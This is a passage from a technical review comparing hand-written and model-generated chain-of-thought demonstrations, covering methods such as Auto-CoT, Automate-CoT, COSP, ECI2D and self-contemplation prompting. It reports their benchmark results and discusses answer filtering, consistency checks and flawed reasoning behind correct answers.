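Average scores over the ten tests were 63.8 percent with the instruction alone, 70.6 with hand-written reasoning and 71.7 with Auto-CoT. Adding either kind of demonstration made much more difference than the choice between them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that Auto-CoT "consistently matches or exceeds" hand-written demonstrations. In the abstract for the 2023 conference where they presented the work, they used the milder phrase "on par".

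Demonstrations without reasoning did best on both commonsense tests. The gap was only half a point on StrategyQA. On CommonsenseQA, Auto-CoT and hand-written reasoning scored within a point of each other, but answer-only demonstrations beat them by 5.1 and 6.0 points respectively. With no demonstrations, the model scored 72.6 percent on CommonsenseQA, and adding "Let's think step by step" lowered this to 64.6. Auto-CoT is an especially odd choice for this test because it uses that instruction to generate its demonstrations.

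Zhang and colleagues repeated three of the tests with code-davinci-002, also known as Codex:

| Test | Instruction only | Hand-written reasoning | Auto-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 64.8 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K | 31.8 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| AddSub | 65.6 | 84.6 | 91.9 |

Here the hand-written set scored 3.6 points higher on MultiArith, about 22 questions, so "consistently" holds only for the first model. Codex solved less than a third of GSM8K with the instruction alone, but almost two thirds with examples it had written under those same conditions. Since it wrote the examples itself, much of their benefit can't have come from knowledge it lacked.

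### How far the parity holds

On text-davinci-002, hand-written and generated demonstrations score within one point of each other on eight of the ten tests. On MultiArith the gap is two questions out of 600. The sampling error of a single score is roughly 1.1 points on MultiArith, 1.4 on GSM8K and 3 on AQuA, so none of those three gaps is strong evidence of a difference on its own. The ten results together are slightly stronger evidence. Auto-CoT led on nine tests and tied on the tenth, and if the two methods were equally good, it would lead on all nine untied tests by luck only about once in 500 tries.

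But a small, steady lead could also come from differences in how the two methods were run. Zhang and colleagues copied the text-davinci-002 scores for hand-written demonstrations from Wei and colleagues, and the zero-shot scores from Kojima and colleagues, then averaged three runs of their own method. Kojima and colleagues had also run the same eight hand-written examples on the same model, and they got 93.0 percent on MultiArith and 48.7 percent on GSM8K. With those scores as the baseline, Auto-CoT's 92.0 and 47.9 percent would have trailed on both tests instead of leading.

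Most of Auto-CoT's demonstrations begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step", and so does the prompt for the test question. The original hand-written demonstrations don't include the phrase. When Kojima and colleagues added it to them, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.7 to 51.5 percent, 3.6 points above Auto-CoT, while accuracy on MultiArith barely changed (92.8 percent). This version of the hand-written demonstrations is the closest available match to Auto-CoT's format.

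The copied zero-shot scores, on the other hand, favor the bare instruction. Kojima and colleagues published two scores for most tests, using two different phrases to extract the answer, and the table nearly always uses the higher one. Auto-CoT's lead therefore looks slightly smaller than it might have.

The questions in the demonstrations differ as well. One hand-written set served five of the six arithmetic tests, while Auto-CoT built a separate set for each. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage of Auto-CoT, and it is one for users, who get a new set without writing anything. But it confounds the comparison of who writes better reasoning. The MathQA results of Fu and colleagues showed how much the right kind of question can improve accuracy by itself, and Auto-CoT's largest lead over the hand-written set, 3.5 points on AddSub, could easily come from showing the model AddSub questions.

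Those questions came from the test itself. Auto-CoT doesn't use the test's answers, so this isn't cheating in the usual sense, but the method can fit its examples to the exact questions it will face, which the people who wrote the hand-written set could not do. If the demonstration questions also stayed in the test, the model was tested on them with a solution already in the prompt. With eight questions out of 600, that could shift the MultiArith score by at most 1.3 points, which is small but larger than the 0.3-point gap.

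Auto-CoT's other sizeable lead, 2.7 points on coin flip, is too large to be sampling error. But with LaMDA, scores from different human authors' demonstrations had varied most on this task, so another author's demonstrations could have scored much lower, or about as high as Auto-CoT's 99.9 percent.

### Re-runs on later models

Two later papers ran both methods side by side on newer OpenAI models, as baselines for methods of their own. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) covers the six arithmetic tests with text-davinci-003, and Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, covered all ten with gpt-3.5-turbo. The table gives Auto-CoT's score minus the hand-written score, in points, for all four models:

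| Test | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | +0.3 | −3.6 | +1.9 | −2.3 |
| GSM8K | +1.0 | +3.4 | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| AddSub | +3.5 | +7.3 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| AQuA | +0.7 | – | −6.7 | −4.3 |
| SingleEq | +0.4 | – | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| SVAMP | +0.6 | – | −2.2 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | +0.9 | – | – | −1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 0.0 | – | – | −6.8 |
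| Last letters | +0.7 | – | – | −5.4 |
| Coin flip | +2.7 | – | – | +4.0 |

In these re-runs the hand-written set scored slightly higher on average, with 77.6 percent against 75.9 on text-davinci-003 and 80.9 against 79.2 on gpt-3.5-turbo. Auto-CoT led on one of six tests with the first model and three of ten with the second. Among tests with few possible answers, it did worst on AQuA and StrategyQA, where its own prompts also contained a high share of mistakes. Jin and Lu had an interest in showing Auto-CoT's weaknesses, since their method is a modification of it, but the text-davinci-003 results show the same pattern. For models of that generation, Auto-CoT probably scores within about two points of the standard hand-written set, and which one scores higher depends on the model and the set-up.

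The same text-davinci-003 experiment also tested a longer zero-shot instruction, which told the model to understand the problem, extract the relevant numbers, make a plan and carry it out, calculating carefully. With this instruction the model averaged 76.7 percent, between its scores with Auto-CoT and with the hand-written set. By then, a carefully worded instruction could provide most of the arithmetic gain that had come from examples.

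Jin and Lu also objected to Auto-CoT's reliance on diversity, because eight unrelated questions can bring eight styles of solution, some of them irrelevant to the question at hand. Their method, ECHO, starts with clustered questions and generated rationales much as Auto-CoT does. The model then rewrites the rationales one at a time, in random order, using the other demonstrations as examples, including any already rewritten. The solutions gradually become more similar in style. After one round, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 80.9 percent, level with the hand-written set. With four rounds and a larger starting pool, it averaged 82.0 percent.

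Their explanation assumes that each round produces rationales at least as good as the last, but the model has no answer key to check them against. With the larger pool, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5 percent after one round to 76.9 after four. The overall gain still suggests that part of Auto-CoT's deficit came from inconsistent style, which a person writing all eight solutions avoids without trying.

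Shum and colleagues found that clustering generally beat the hand-written set. On GSM8K, however, it picked mostly problems with three or four steps, missed the harder ones, and scored 2.6 points below their own method, which filters by known answers.

Outside the standard tests, the comparison depends on how many examples people would otherwise write. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), a single demonstration worked better with a human explanation than with a generated one. But generated explanations made it possible to use five demonstrations, and that prompt had the highest accuracy. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compares human and generated rationales on three Claude models, using prompts with 3 to 300 demonstrations. The generated rationales generally did better, even when the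 number of demonstrations was the same.

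## Checking and selecting what the model wrote

Auto-CoT's length limits remove some wrong solutions, but not those that are short and tidy. To catch these, a script has to compare the solution with something else. Many datasets supply the correct answers. Where none exist, people can write a few examples for the model to build on, or the script can compare the model's repeated attempts at the same question.

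### Filtering by known answers

Automate-CoT, the method of Shum and colleagues, suits tasks where someone has recorded the correct answers but not the reasoning. It works in four steps:

1. The model solves each labelled question once. Its prompt contains the usual four to eight hand-written demonstrations or, if there are none, only "Let's think step by step".
2. A script discards every solution whose final answer differs from the label. This is answer filtering. The main experiments kept a pool of 100 solutions.
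3. A search algorithm picks an ordered combination of four to eight solutions, using 100 labelled questions for training and 100 for validation.
4. The chosen combination goes before every test question.

Eight places and 100 candidates allow more than seven quadrillion prompts, so the search can't test them all. It also can't follow the gradient of the error back through the network, the usual way to train one, because OpenAI gave users no access to the model's internals. Shum and colleagues used a policy gradient instead, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the results of trials. For each place i in the prompt, the algorithm keeps a list pᵢ with one probability per candidate. It draws I complete prompts from these lists and measures the loss L of each, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. It then estimates how the loss changes with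 pᵢ:

gᵢ = 1/(I − 1) · Σₖ (L(Tₖ) − L̄) · ∇ log P(tᵢ)

Here Tₖ is the k-th prompt, L̄ is the average loss over all I prompts, and tᵢ is the candidate in position i of Tₖ. The algorithm replaces pᵢ with pᵢ − ηgᵢ, where η is a small step size, and adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

If three prompts have losses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, so the update makes the candidates in the first prompt more likely and those in the third less likely. Without subtracting the average, the update would make the candidates in all three prompts less likely, by different amounts, because every loss is positive. The updates would still be right in the long run but much noisier, which is why the researchers call their version "variance-reduced".

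With code-davinci-002, the scores were (percent correct):

| Test | Hand-written, one answer | Automate-CoT, one answer | Hand-written, vote of 40 | Automate-CoT, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 84.0 |
| StrategyQA | 73.2 | 75.3 | 79.8 | 80.6 |
| Last letters | 70.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
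| Average of 11 tests | 74.2 | 76.9 | 80.6 | 82.8 |

The search seems to matter more than the filter. When Shum and colleagues picked demonstrations from the pool at random, accuracy varied a lot between draws. On average, the random sets beat the hand-written one on some tests, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, but not on others. With a pool of only ten candidates, even the full method did no better than the hand-written set. The order of the demonstrations also had a small effect on accuracy. The chosen GSM8K prompt scored 68.4 percent, while five random shuffles of it averaged 67.1.

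The method works almost as well without the hand-written examples in step 1. On GSM8K with the weaker text-davinci-002, it scored 49.1 percent without them and 49.7 percent with them, while prompting directly with the hand-written examples scored 46.9 percent.

Automate-CoT's gains are over demonstrations that people wrote without any labelled data or trial runs. On GSM8K with the same model, it scored about the same as Active-Prompt, both with one answer per question and with a vote over 40 answers. So on this test, its lead over hand-written demonstrations mostly disappears when people also choose carefully which questions to write them for.

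### Filling longer prompts

GPT-3 could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, which limited Automate-CoT to a few demonstrations. Later models can read far more, and in 2024 Agarwal and colleagues proposed filling the extra space with generated solutions. In their method, reinforced in-context learning (Reinforced ICL), the model writes several solutions to each training question and a script keeps those that reach the correct answer, without searching for the best combination.

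*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, a 2025 paper that uses the method as its baseline, describes it as outperforming ordinary demonstrations over a wide range of prompt sizes. The paper uses a variant that shows the model the correct answer and asks for an explanation that leads to it. This variant needs only one attempt per question, but the model writes every rationale to justify an answer it already has.

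Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared hand-written prompts with Reinforced ICL on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, in *From Observation to Intervention*. They used eight demonstrations for the arithmetic tests and three for the others, so the comparison tests Reinforced ICL's filter, not the effect of long prompts.

| Test | Llama, hand-written | Llama, Reinforced ICL | Qwen, hand-written | Qwen, Reinforced ICL |
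|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0 | 81.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 |
| SVAMP | 81.3 | 84.8 | 93.4 | 93.9 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 75.3 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 86.5 |
| DROP | 76.5 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 72.7 |
| Date understanding | 73.2 | 53.6 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Object counting | 86.0 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Word sorting | 54.0 | 50.8 | 29.2 | 22.0 |

GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with altered details, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic based on a passage. The generated demonstrations did better on arithmetic and mostly worse on the other tests. Part of the gap on the last three tests arose because the generated demonstrations for them came from DROP and showed the wrong kind of question. This doesn't explain the gap on DROP itself, where the hand-written prompt led by 1.5 points on Llama and 6.5 on Qwen.

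A longer prompt may help partly because it is more likely to contain the few examples that matter. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Few to Many*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on three reasoning tasks. They measured accuracy with many random subsets of the filtered examples and used the results to estimate how much each example contributed. On one task, fewer than 20 of the best examples did almost as well as all 42. On another, about ten of the best did at least as well as thirty of the worst. All of these examples had passed the answer filter, so a correct answer is a poor guide to how useful a demonstration will be.

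BRIDGE searches for the best subset of examples, has the model solve the training questions again with that subset in the prompt, filters the new solutions, and repeats. In a preliminary test, solutions that the model wrote after seeing the five best examples outperformed the original ones at every prompt size.

### Growing a few examples into many

In *Synthetic Prompting*, Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023) started with two to eight hand-written examples, called seeds, and had the model write both new questions and their solutions. Each solution is a short Python program with one step per line, and running it gives the answer.

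In the backward step, the model receives a topic word, such as "tax", and a target number of steps. It writes a program of that length, then a question that the program answers. When the model wrote questions without first writing a program, they were more often vague or impossible to answer. A script removes duplicates, questions that repeat a run of five words, and questions that don't mention the topic.

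The forward step replaces the program. The model sees the seeds followed by the new question and writes three programs. If at least two give the same answer, the script keeps the shortest of those that agree, and otherwise it discards the question. Shao and colleagues found these programs more precise than those from the backward step, because the model had an exact question to work from.

After 1,000 rounds, a script groups the surviving examples into eight clusters by meaning and picks the example with the longest program from each. The model, text-davinci-003, then uses these eight as demonstrations for every test question.

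The fairest baseline is a prompt with eight seeds, since it has the same number of demonstrations as the synthetic set. The synthetic set scored 2.1 points higher than this baseline on GSM8K (73.9 versus 71.8 percent), 4.0 higher on GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers, and 1.1 higher on SingleOp, a set of one-step problems. It tied on SVAMP and scored 0.4 points lower on ASDiv. The paper's largest gain, 15.6 points, was on a word-copying task with only 32 questions, so it represents five more correct answers. The baseline for that task also had only two demonstrations, while the synthetic set had eight.

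A simpler version, in which the model only imitated the seed questions, scored 71.6 percent on GSM8K, no better than the seeds alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from controlling topic and difficulty.

### Agreement in place of an answer key

Without labels or seeds, a script can still check how consistently the model answers. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, COSP, on the observation that answers a model gives consistently are more often correct.

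In the first stage, the model solves every test question seven times with the step-by-step instruction. For each question, the script keeps only the solutions that reach the most common answer. It also computes H, the entropy from Active-Prompt divided by ln 7, the highest value that seven answers can give. H is 0 if all seven agree, about 0.21 for a split of six to one, and 1 if all seven differ. Active-Prompt picks the most uncertain questions because a person can supply the right answers. COSP has no such person, so it picks the most certain ones.

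The script then adds a penalty for repetition. One demonstration reached the right answer but stated the same sum four times. Given this demonstration, PaLM answered a question about Henry's birthday money by writing "He had 11 dollars" over and over. The script measures repetition as the average similarity between the phrases of a rationale, adds it to the entropy with a weight of 0.2, and picks the solution with the lowest total. It picks four more in the same way, with a further penalty for similarity to those already chosen.

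In the second stage, the model solves each question seven more times with the five demonstrations in its prompt. The most common of all 14 answers is the final one. For the comparison, the other methods also took a vote of 14, and the hand-written prompt held five of the standard demonstrations, drawn at random. The averages over six tests of arithmetic and common sense were:

| Model | Instruction only | Auto-CoT | COSP | Hand-written |
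|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62 billion parameters | 55.9 | 49.5 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 80.2 | 83.4 | 83.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |

COSP's average is within 1.5 points of the hand-written prompt's on all three models, but the results differ by type of test. The hand-written prompt scored higher in five of the six comparisons on the two commonsense tests. These tests have only two or five possible answers, so a model that is guessing will often agree with itself by luck. For GPT-3, entropy was almost unrelated to correctness on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions.

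The check also fails when the model is too weak for the task. GPT-3 solved only 10.2 percent of GSM8K problems with the instruction alone. Most of the demonstrations COSP chose were wrong, and accuracy fell to 8.7 percent, compared with 16.7 percent with the hand-written prompt. When Wan and colleagues started from five hand-written examples and had COSP add three, accuracy rose to 17.7 percent.

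### Why consistent mistakes pass

Agreement measures a model's confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the model takes "the rest" of the potatoes to mean the whole batch every time, all seven attempts give the same wrong number, H is 0, and the wrong solution ranks among the best candidates.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more from the same model and called the error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, agreement checks may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining mistakes.

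Tan and colleagues also measured how often an entropy-based detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would give 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Different models seldom make the same self-consistent error. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 with 14 billion got consistently wrong. Comparing two models' answers should therefore catch more errors than sampling one model repeatedly, although results for arithmetic could differ from those for questions of fact.

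### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answer filtering compares the model's answer with a label, so it catches mistakes the model makes consistently, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Shum and colleagues assumed that correct reasoning is necessary for a correct answer. The 2022 hand check of LaMDA mostly supports this assumption, since only two of 50 solutions with correct answers had reached them by coincidence.

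Later counts are higher, partly because they include any false step and not just lucky answers. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found reasoning errors in 24 (16 percent) of 154 correct answers to very hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The physicists and AI models reviewing the solutions often disagreed about where an error was, and the lead author made the final decision on 16 of the 24, so the exact share is uncertain. *Step-KTO* (2025) reports a wrong step in 27.3 percent of the correct MATH solutions from a model with 8 billion parameters, as judged by another model. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports arithmetic slips in 0.6 to 14.3 percent of the correct answers from five recent models.

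Some of these errors are small slips that don't affect the answer, but others leave the solution without a valid argument. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the term "miracle steps" for solutions that go wrong and then suddenly state a correct equation, and "numerical coincidence" for an invalid method that happens to give the right number. Human annotators examined olympiad solutions for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) and found that most of the flawed reasoning consisted of logical fallacies and guessing.

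Repeated sampling makes the problem worse on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model can only guess among five options. One guess passes the filter 20 percent of the time, but with ten samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. Questions the model can't solve can therefore enter the pool with a fluent rationale for a lucky guess.

### Testing the reasoning on other questions

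Ye and colleagues focus on a related problem. A model may settle on an answer by recalling a pattern and write a plausible justification afterwards. The question, rationale and answer can look the same whether the reasoning produced the answer or followed it, so no filter that only observes them can tell the cases apart. Their method, ECI2D, is an intervention, which means that it applies the reasoning to a different question and checks the result:

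1. The model solves a training question in words and also writes the solution as a Python program. A script keeps it only if the answer is correct.
2. A search finds three training questions with the same logical structure, first by similarity of meaning and then by asking a model to compare them.
3. The model puts the numbers from each of these questions into the program and leaves its steps unchanged.
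4. A computer runs the programs. If the share of correct answers reaches a threshold, the original solution joins the pool.

For example, if someone buys 2 boxes of 2 pens, a program might find the total by adding 2 + 2. The answer filter keeps this program because 4 is correct. When the question is changed to 3 boxes of 5 pens, the same program gives 8 instead of 15, so the intervention rejects it.

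On the arithmetic training questions, the answer filter kept 86 percent of the solutions from Llama and 93 percent from Qwen, while ECI2D kept 52 and 57 percent. Accuracy on DROP rose from 75.0 to 80.9 percent on Llama and from 72.7 to 80.5 percent on Qwen, surpassing the hand-written prompts. On the hardest version of GSM-Symbolic, Qwen's accuracy rose from 58.1 to 65.3 percent. The gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, within the variation between runs. Adding programs to the demonstrations without the intervention did not produce these gains, so they seem to come from the ECI2D filter.

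But the results depend on how many similar questions are used to test each solution. When Ye and colleagues used five instead of three, Qwen's score fell to 56.3 percent on the hardest GSM-Symbolic questions and from 91.7 to 87.8 percent on GSM8K, both lower than with plain answer filtering. A stricter test leaves fewer and less varied examples, and it also rejects sound solutions when the supposedly similar questions differ slightly in structure.

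Passing the test shows that the written procedure works on a family of questions, which is useful in a demonstration however the model reached its original answer. It doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning it wrote. Ye and colleagues accept that passing is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, and add that the model may silently fix a faulty rationale when turning it into a program.

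### Agents that reuse their successful runs

An agent is a system in which a model acts in steps, such as opening a cupboard in a simulated house, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. A record of a run can serve as a demonstration for later tasks, and it can be checked by the outcome of the task instead of an answer key.

In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) started with a few human-written runs. The agent attempted training tasks and stored every successful run. At each decision, it retrieved the parts of stored runs most similar to its current situation. Success rose from 73 to 89 percent on ALFWorld's household tasks, from 55 to 64 percent on Wordcraft, a crafting game, and from 75 to 79 percent on database queries. The ALFWorld gain was larger than that from replacing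 GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o.

Success is a weak filter here for the same reason that a correct answer is. An agent can open the wrong cupboards, turn back and still finish, and the stored run then shows the detour as well as the solution. Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful runs led to failures when the agent reused them. To find the better ones, they scored each run τ by what happened when the agent retrieved it:

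Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

where oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if not, and fᵢ(τ) is how often the agent retrieved the run during that task. A run that the agent retrieved five times in successful tasks and five times in failed ones scores 0.5. For each training task, they kept only the successful run with the highest score. With this and a second technique that discards whole databases with poor results, success on ALFWorld reached 93 percent. The score has an obvious flaw, because a good run that the agent retrieves mostly for hard tasks will look bad.

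An agent can learn from its memory to link things that merely occur together. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld. When the task is to heat something, the agent retrieves past runs that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the correct action. The agent may learn to go there whenever its memory mentions one, whatever the task. Here the type of task, which the agent can observe, causes both the retrieval and the correct action. In other cases the common cause is something missing from the memory, such as a user's unstated preference.

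A third kind of false link comes from the rule for what to store. Suppose a run can succeed because the plan was good or because the task was easy. If the agent stores only successes, nearly all the bad plans in its memory will come from easy tasks, so bad plans will seem connected to easy tasks.

The study tested four memory systems with three models on household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping. Every system raised accuracy on ordinary tasks but also made the agents more likely to follow misleading patterns in memory. Better retrieval doesn't solve this, because a system that is good at finding relevant entries is also good at finding misleading ones.

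The proposed fix, CAMEL, treats each memory entry as a vector and subtracts the average of the entries from the same step, which removes what they share only because of the situation. At retrieval, it lowers the rank of entries whose ranking depends on such shared context. With Llama 4 and a memory system called G-Memory, accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 83.4 to 91.0 percent. The rate of misled reasoning fell from 57.6 to 38.3 percent for unrecorded causes and from 34.2 to 15.8 percent for false links created by storage. The researchers built these tests to trigger the problem, so the rates give little indication of how often it arises in ordinary use.

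CAMEL also decides whether to store an entry based on how much it differs from existing ones, regardless of whether the run succeeded. Sarukkai and colleagues, by contrast, stored only successful runs to keep bad examples out.

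## Generating new examples for each question

The methods covered so far prepare their demonstrations in advance and reuse them. In two methods from 2023, the model instead writes new examples for each question it answers. Nobody needs to supply questions, solutions or an answer key, and the examples can resemble the question at hand. This resemblance can hurt as well as help, because the Auto-CoT experiments showed that a model tends to fail on similar questions in the same way.

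### Recalling problems in a single answer

Analogical prompting is named after the way people tackle an unfamiliar problem by remembering a similar one. The model recalls a few related problems, solves them, and then solves the given problem, all in one response. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant or Random*, print the prompt for maths, which in outline runs:

> You will solve a maths problem. Start by recalling problems like it.
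>
> Initial problem: [the question]
>
> Analogous problems: write five varied problems related to the initial one. For each, state the problem, explain the solution and give the answer.
>
> Solution to the initial problem: copy out the question, explain the solution and give the answer.

The recalled problems aren't strictly demonstrations, because they are in the model's response and not in its prompt. They can still work like demonstrations, since the model's output also affects what it writes next.

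According to Qin and colleagues, the original experiments found that analogical prompting consistently beat both the step-by-step instruction and supplied examples. Later results are more mixed. Michelman, Baratalipour and Abueg (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory*, compared it with the step-by-step instruction on two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra (percent correct, one answer per question):

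| Test | Pro, instruction | Pro, analogical | Ultra, instruction | Ultra, analogical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 47 | 53 | 49 | 52 |
| Coloured objects | 84 | 80 | 80 | 82 |
| Shuffled objects | 49 | 36 | 78 | 25 |

In FOLIO, the model must decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical statements. The second test covers the colours and positions of objects in a scene. In the third, several people swap objects and the model must track who ends up with what. Analogical prompting helped a little on the logic test but lowered Ultra's score on the swapping test by 53 points. The model may have confused the swaps in the puzzles it invented with those in the real question.

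Examples can help on this task. When the prompt included stored solutions to real training questions, which had passed an answer filter, Pro scored 82 percent and Ultra 92. But on FOLIO, Pro scored 12 percent and Ultra 26 with the same approach, both worse than guessing among the three possible answers.

### Writing the examples first

Self-contemplation prompting, or SEC, splits the work into two prompts. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?*, describe the steps:

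1. The first prompt contains the test question and an instruction to write similar questions with step-by-step solutions and answers, in a fixed format.
2. A script extracts the examples. If they don't fit the format, the model tries again with slightly different wording and more randomness.
3. The second prompt is an ordinary few-shot prompt, with the new examples as demonstrations before the test question.

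Li and colleagues compared SEC with prompts that supplied the same number of demonstrations, four or five depending on the test. ARC contains grade-school science questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, C-Eval is a similar Chinese test, and HumanEval has 164 programming problems. All scores are for prompts with reasoning, except on HumanEval, where the model wrote only code.

| Test | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, supplied | GPT-3.5, SEC | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, supplied | GPT-4, SEC |
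|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.4 | 77.4 | 77.0 | 86.7 | 92.0 | 92.1 |
| MATH | 31.7 | 31.2 | 33.5 | 32.6 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| ARC | 84.1 | 87.9 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| MMLU | 60.5 | 69.6 | 71.4 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| C-Eval | 50.5 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
| HumanEval | 48.8 | 73.8 | 75.6 | 67.0 | 83.5 | 83.0 |

SEC always scored within 2.3 points of the supplied demonstrations, and usually within one or two. On the open 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the gap was at most 1.2 points. SEC beat the prompt without examples on every test with all three models.

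The supplied demonstrations were not all hand-written. For ARC, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write the rationales through the ChatGPT website, so on that test GPT-3.5's explanations were compared with a stronger model's. With GPT-3.5, SEC also did about as well as Auto-CoT without needing the full set of test questions. It scored 77.0 percent against 77.5 on GSM8K and 86.9 against 87.8 on ARC.

Average accuracy is similar with the two kinds of demonstration, but results on individual questions differ considerably. On about 22 percent of GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 was right with one kind and wrong with the other, and it was wrong with both on only 11.8 percent. Some of this variation would presumably occur between any two prompts.

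### Relevant examples or correct ones

Li and colleagues checked the examples behind 20 right and 20 wrong answers on GSM8K. All five examples were correct for 13 of the right answers but only two of the wrong ones. This doesn't establish that incorrect examples cause wrong answers, since a hard question may lead to hard examples.

To separate relevance from correctness, Qin and colleagues kept the analogical prompt but changed the kind of problem that gpt-3.5-turbo had to recall. The figures are averages over three samples of 500 questions for GSM8K and MATH, and over five reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection.

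| Recalled examples | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant to the question | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| "Not applicable" to the question | 75.5 | 36.1 | 61.9 |
| Random maths problems | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random problems, not maths | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Random biology questions | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

For BIG-Bench Hard, "random maths problems" means random problems of the same type as the task, and "not maths" means problems of other types. Relevant examples ranked first on BIG-Bench Hard but last on both maths tests, behind examples such as questions about photosynthesis. The model had followed the instruction, since its relevant examples were much closer in meaning to the test question than the others.

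The likely explanation is that relevant problems are harder to solve. Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind on MATH by hand. The solutions were correct for 62 percent of the relevant problems, 72 percent of the "not applicable" ones and 86 percent of the random maths problems. One test question is to find how many pairs of positive integers A and B satisfy AAA + BBB = 666 in base 7. In the model's relevant example, two three-digit numbers in some base add up to 777, reversing the digits of one changes the sum to 888, and the task is to find the base. No base works, because in base b the reversal changes the sum by a multiple of b² − 1, which is divisible by b + 1, but the difference between 888 and 777 is b² + b + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by b + 1.

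Qin and colleagues tested correctness directly by moving the recalled examples into a new prompt and having GPT-4 replace the answers. Accuracy with relevant examples rose from 71.2 to 75.2 percent on GSM8K and from 37.0 to 44.4 percent on MATH. GPT-4 may also have explained its solutions better, so the gain might not come from correctness alone. Replacing the answers with random numbers lowered the original scores by only about a point, to 70.0 and 36.0.

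Qin and colleagues did not run a baseline without examples because they relied on the original paper for that comparison. Li and colleagues got 73.4 percent on GSM8K with the step-by-step instruction and a version of the same model, above the 71.5 percent for relevant examples. The model versions and samples differ, but the advantage of analogical prompting over a bare instruction looks doubtful here. Accuracy was 75.7 percent with a fixed set of five random maths problems that the model wrote once and a person checked.

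### Creating an example or reading it

Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, argue that these methods work because the model creates the problems, and that the finished examples matter little. They tested five models in three ways:

- Zero-shot: the model answers the question directly.
- Integrated: the model creates a related problem with its answer, then answers the test question in the same response.
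- Decoupled: the model creates the problem in one prompt, and a second prompt presents it as an example before the test question.

Analogical prompting is an integrated method, and SEC is a decoupled one. In one illustration, the model is asked how many ways 5 distinguishable balls can be put into 3 distinguishable boxes. It first writes and answers the same question with 4 balls and 2 boxes (16), then correctly answers the original (243).

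The results, in percent correct, were:

| Model | GSM8K, zero-shot | GSM8K, integrated | GSM8K, decoupled | MATH, zero-shot | MATH, integrated | MATH, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8 | 57.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 | 39.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.9 | 54.6 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.0 | 41.2 | 36.5 | 34.4 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7 | 35.2 | 33.6 | 25.3 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
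| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.1 | 16.5 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 12.9 | 9.9 |

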